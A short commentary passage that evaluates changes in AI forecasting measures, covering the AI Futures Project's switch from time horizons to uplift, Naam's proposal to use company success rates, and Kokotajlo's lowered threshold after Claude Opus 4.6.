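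The AI Futures Project's switch from time horizons to uplift in August 2026 is also defensible. The milestone stayed the same. The forecasters changed measures because nobody knew which time horizon an Automated Coder would need. They also kept the old measure, which gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, so the switch can't have rescued a failing forecast.

Naam thinks the forecasters now need to change measures again and rely on success rates from companies' own work. He still calls many of their past predictions "stunningly accurate". His proposal follows from their own reasoning, because they were always trying to predict real research and used benchmarks when they had nothing better.

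Kokotajlo's decision in April to lower his required time horizon, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, is more questionable. He had stated the old threshold beforehand, but not what result would justify changing it. People accuse sceptics of raising their thresholds after seeing a good model, and he made the same kind of change in the opposite direction. He disclosed the change and gave his reason, and he may well have been right. But if a good model can lower the threshold, he should also say which disappointing result would raise it.
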